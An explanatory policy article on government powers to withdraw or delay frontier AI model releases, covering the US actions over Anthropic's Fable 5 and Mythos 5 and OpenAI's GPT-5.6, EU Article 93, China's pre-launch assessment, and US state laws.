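In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the emergency order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or the evaluation may have covered classified matters that its view of the safeguards does not reflect.

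### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

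The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about other partners.

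Anthropic also publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supplying staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard. It described these four commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The government may have demanded some of them in exchange for lifting the controls, but neither side has published an agreement showing whether it did.

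Lutnick was less careful, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that approval was not required.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Lutnick spoke to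 Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the number to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company agreed to the government's request because it saw this as the quickest route to a wider launch.

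OpenAI judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI was planning a phased release because benchmarks can miss some uses, but Altman said publicly that the company had intended an open launch on 26 June. The government therefore set stricter limits than OpenAI's own policy required, at least on who should get the model first.

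Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered the broad release the next day. The request had delayed the release by 13 days. Altman described the talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). If the changes OpenAI made during the talks made the model harder to misuse, they are a good argument for early government access, but an outsider would need to know what they were to judge.

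### Is this a licensing system?

In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the US arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. His earlier article for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps choose who gets it early, and tells the company when it may release it more widely. In his view, no developer could treat a request from the White House as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

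People with different politics concluded that the June order amounted to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had built the worst kind of licensing system, one that is arbitrary, acts after a launch and lacks agreed thresholds.

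The government responds that the framework is voluntary and that export controls are a separate power, which the order left untouched. The order does preserve agencies' existing legal authority, but Kessler himself connected the framework to export controls. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His reply is the best evidence for Conner's argument, because his bureau issues the letters.

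"Licensing" is literally correct for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners. The term fairly describes the effect for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission that no law required. Whether it fits later launches is less clear, since OpenAI appears to have held back Astra in August on its own initiative. There is little public evidence that officials now approve every major American model.

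Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but he worries mainly about abuse. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so Anthropic had reason to doubt that the June letter was only about safety. Conner also imagines officials giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or holding back a model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened, though secret rules would make it hard to find out.

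### What the government has not published

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it. By mid-October, according to Conner, it was still unclear which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a developer that joins may share its model with foreign governments. De Mooy (2026) had raised similar questions in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, including what counts as a covered model. The agencies have a decent reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train for them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or to the name of the official who can lift a restriction.

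Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and relies on cooperation that nobody expects from Chinese laboratories. The strictest American oversight therefore applies to closed models, which are the easiest to withdraw. Withdrawing an open model would have little effect, because developers lose control once they publish the weights, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes.

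Many details of the Anthropic case are also missing. Two Democratic and two Republican House members sent the Commerce Department twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, the test for lifting the controls, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be right, but it doesn't answer whether the department met the Act's requirements.

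### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

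The Commission would normally take other steps first. It can demand documents under Article 91 and test the model itself under Article 92, and its AI Office can then open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to fix the problem. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case. A provider that disagrees can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. This process is slower than sending a letter, but the company learns what it is accused of and can respond.

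The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, including under Article 93, only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not seem to have used Article 93 yet, but it has had that power for only four months.

Article 93 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, but can launch without waiting for a reply. A model is presumed to meet that test if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU, so a company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

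### China's assessment before launch

China comes closest to a general requirement for official consent before a public launch. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators have interpreted this to cover almost any chatbot for the public. Although the measures call the process filing, in practice officials review the documents, test the model and can refuse to accept the filing.

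The assessment mostly covers the model's output. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The rest include discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing every question.

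These tests are a poor guide to whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A model that was very good at hacking but careful about politics might do well on most of them.

The rule does delay launches. Baidu tested its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Some operators skip the process. In 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against misuse of AI, and its targets included services that had not filed. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products for various violations. Local regulators have also penalised small firms that offered the public access to foreign models such as ChatGPT without an assessment. None of the well-documented cases seems to involve a leading developer's main chatbot.

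The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. It is doubtful whether they cover a company that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download, which is how many foreign users get Chinese models.

### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI developers, but none of these laws lets an official approve or block a release. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law imposes similar duties from January 2027. The Illinois law also starts in 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that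 ban. The states can fine a developer that breaks these rules, usually after the model has been released.

### What a company cannot revoke

| Power | Before launch | After launch | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US voluntary framework | Advice, officially | None | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
| US informal request | Depends on the company agreeing | Depends on the company agreeing | GPT-5.6 |
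| US export-control letter | Could require a licence | Can require a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| EU Article 93 | No approval step | Can order withdrawal within the EU | None known |
| China's assessment and filing | Requires clearance | Can suspend the service | Routine |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No power to block | Fines | No release blocked |

Anthropic could end METR's access and OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but neither company could have cancelled the licence requirement of 12 June. Governments can also act against a company that has made no commitments, whereas California's and Delaware's agreements with OpenAI bind only OpenAI. An order that worked within hours would be very valuable if a model already on sale turned out to be dangerous.

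The drawback of these powers is that governments have goals besides safety. China's assessment protects the ruling party as well as the public. The American controls came from a department that also handles trade, under an administration already in a dispute with the company. A government can delay a whole industry's models for a bad reason, while a safety committee that does so costs one developer some sales. A company that depends on the goodwill of officials may also be reluctant to complain.

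Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In its statement on the day of the withdrawal, it supported a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and objected that the letter was none of these. Conner's proposal is similar but adds more protection against abuse. Congress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the decision.

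Microsoft joined them in December 2026 by calling for compulsory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release. These are models whose abilities may be new and whose risks are least understood. Microsoft also wants legislators to set out in advance what officials may do with the results, from requesting information and extra safeguards to restricting a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this proposal, because testing only the most advanced models would probably burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than a company a step behind them. But it also sells those companies' models, so slow testing would cost it money too.

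Requiring a test does not by itself give anyone the power to block a release. The summary of Microsoft's proposal leaves open who could refuse a release after a bad result, and whether a developer could launch if the testers ran out of time. A law would have to settle both points. Otherwise, if a test were unfinished on launch day, officials would again have to rely on phone calls and export-control letters.
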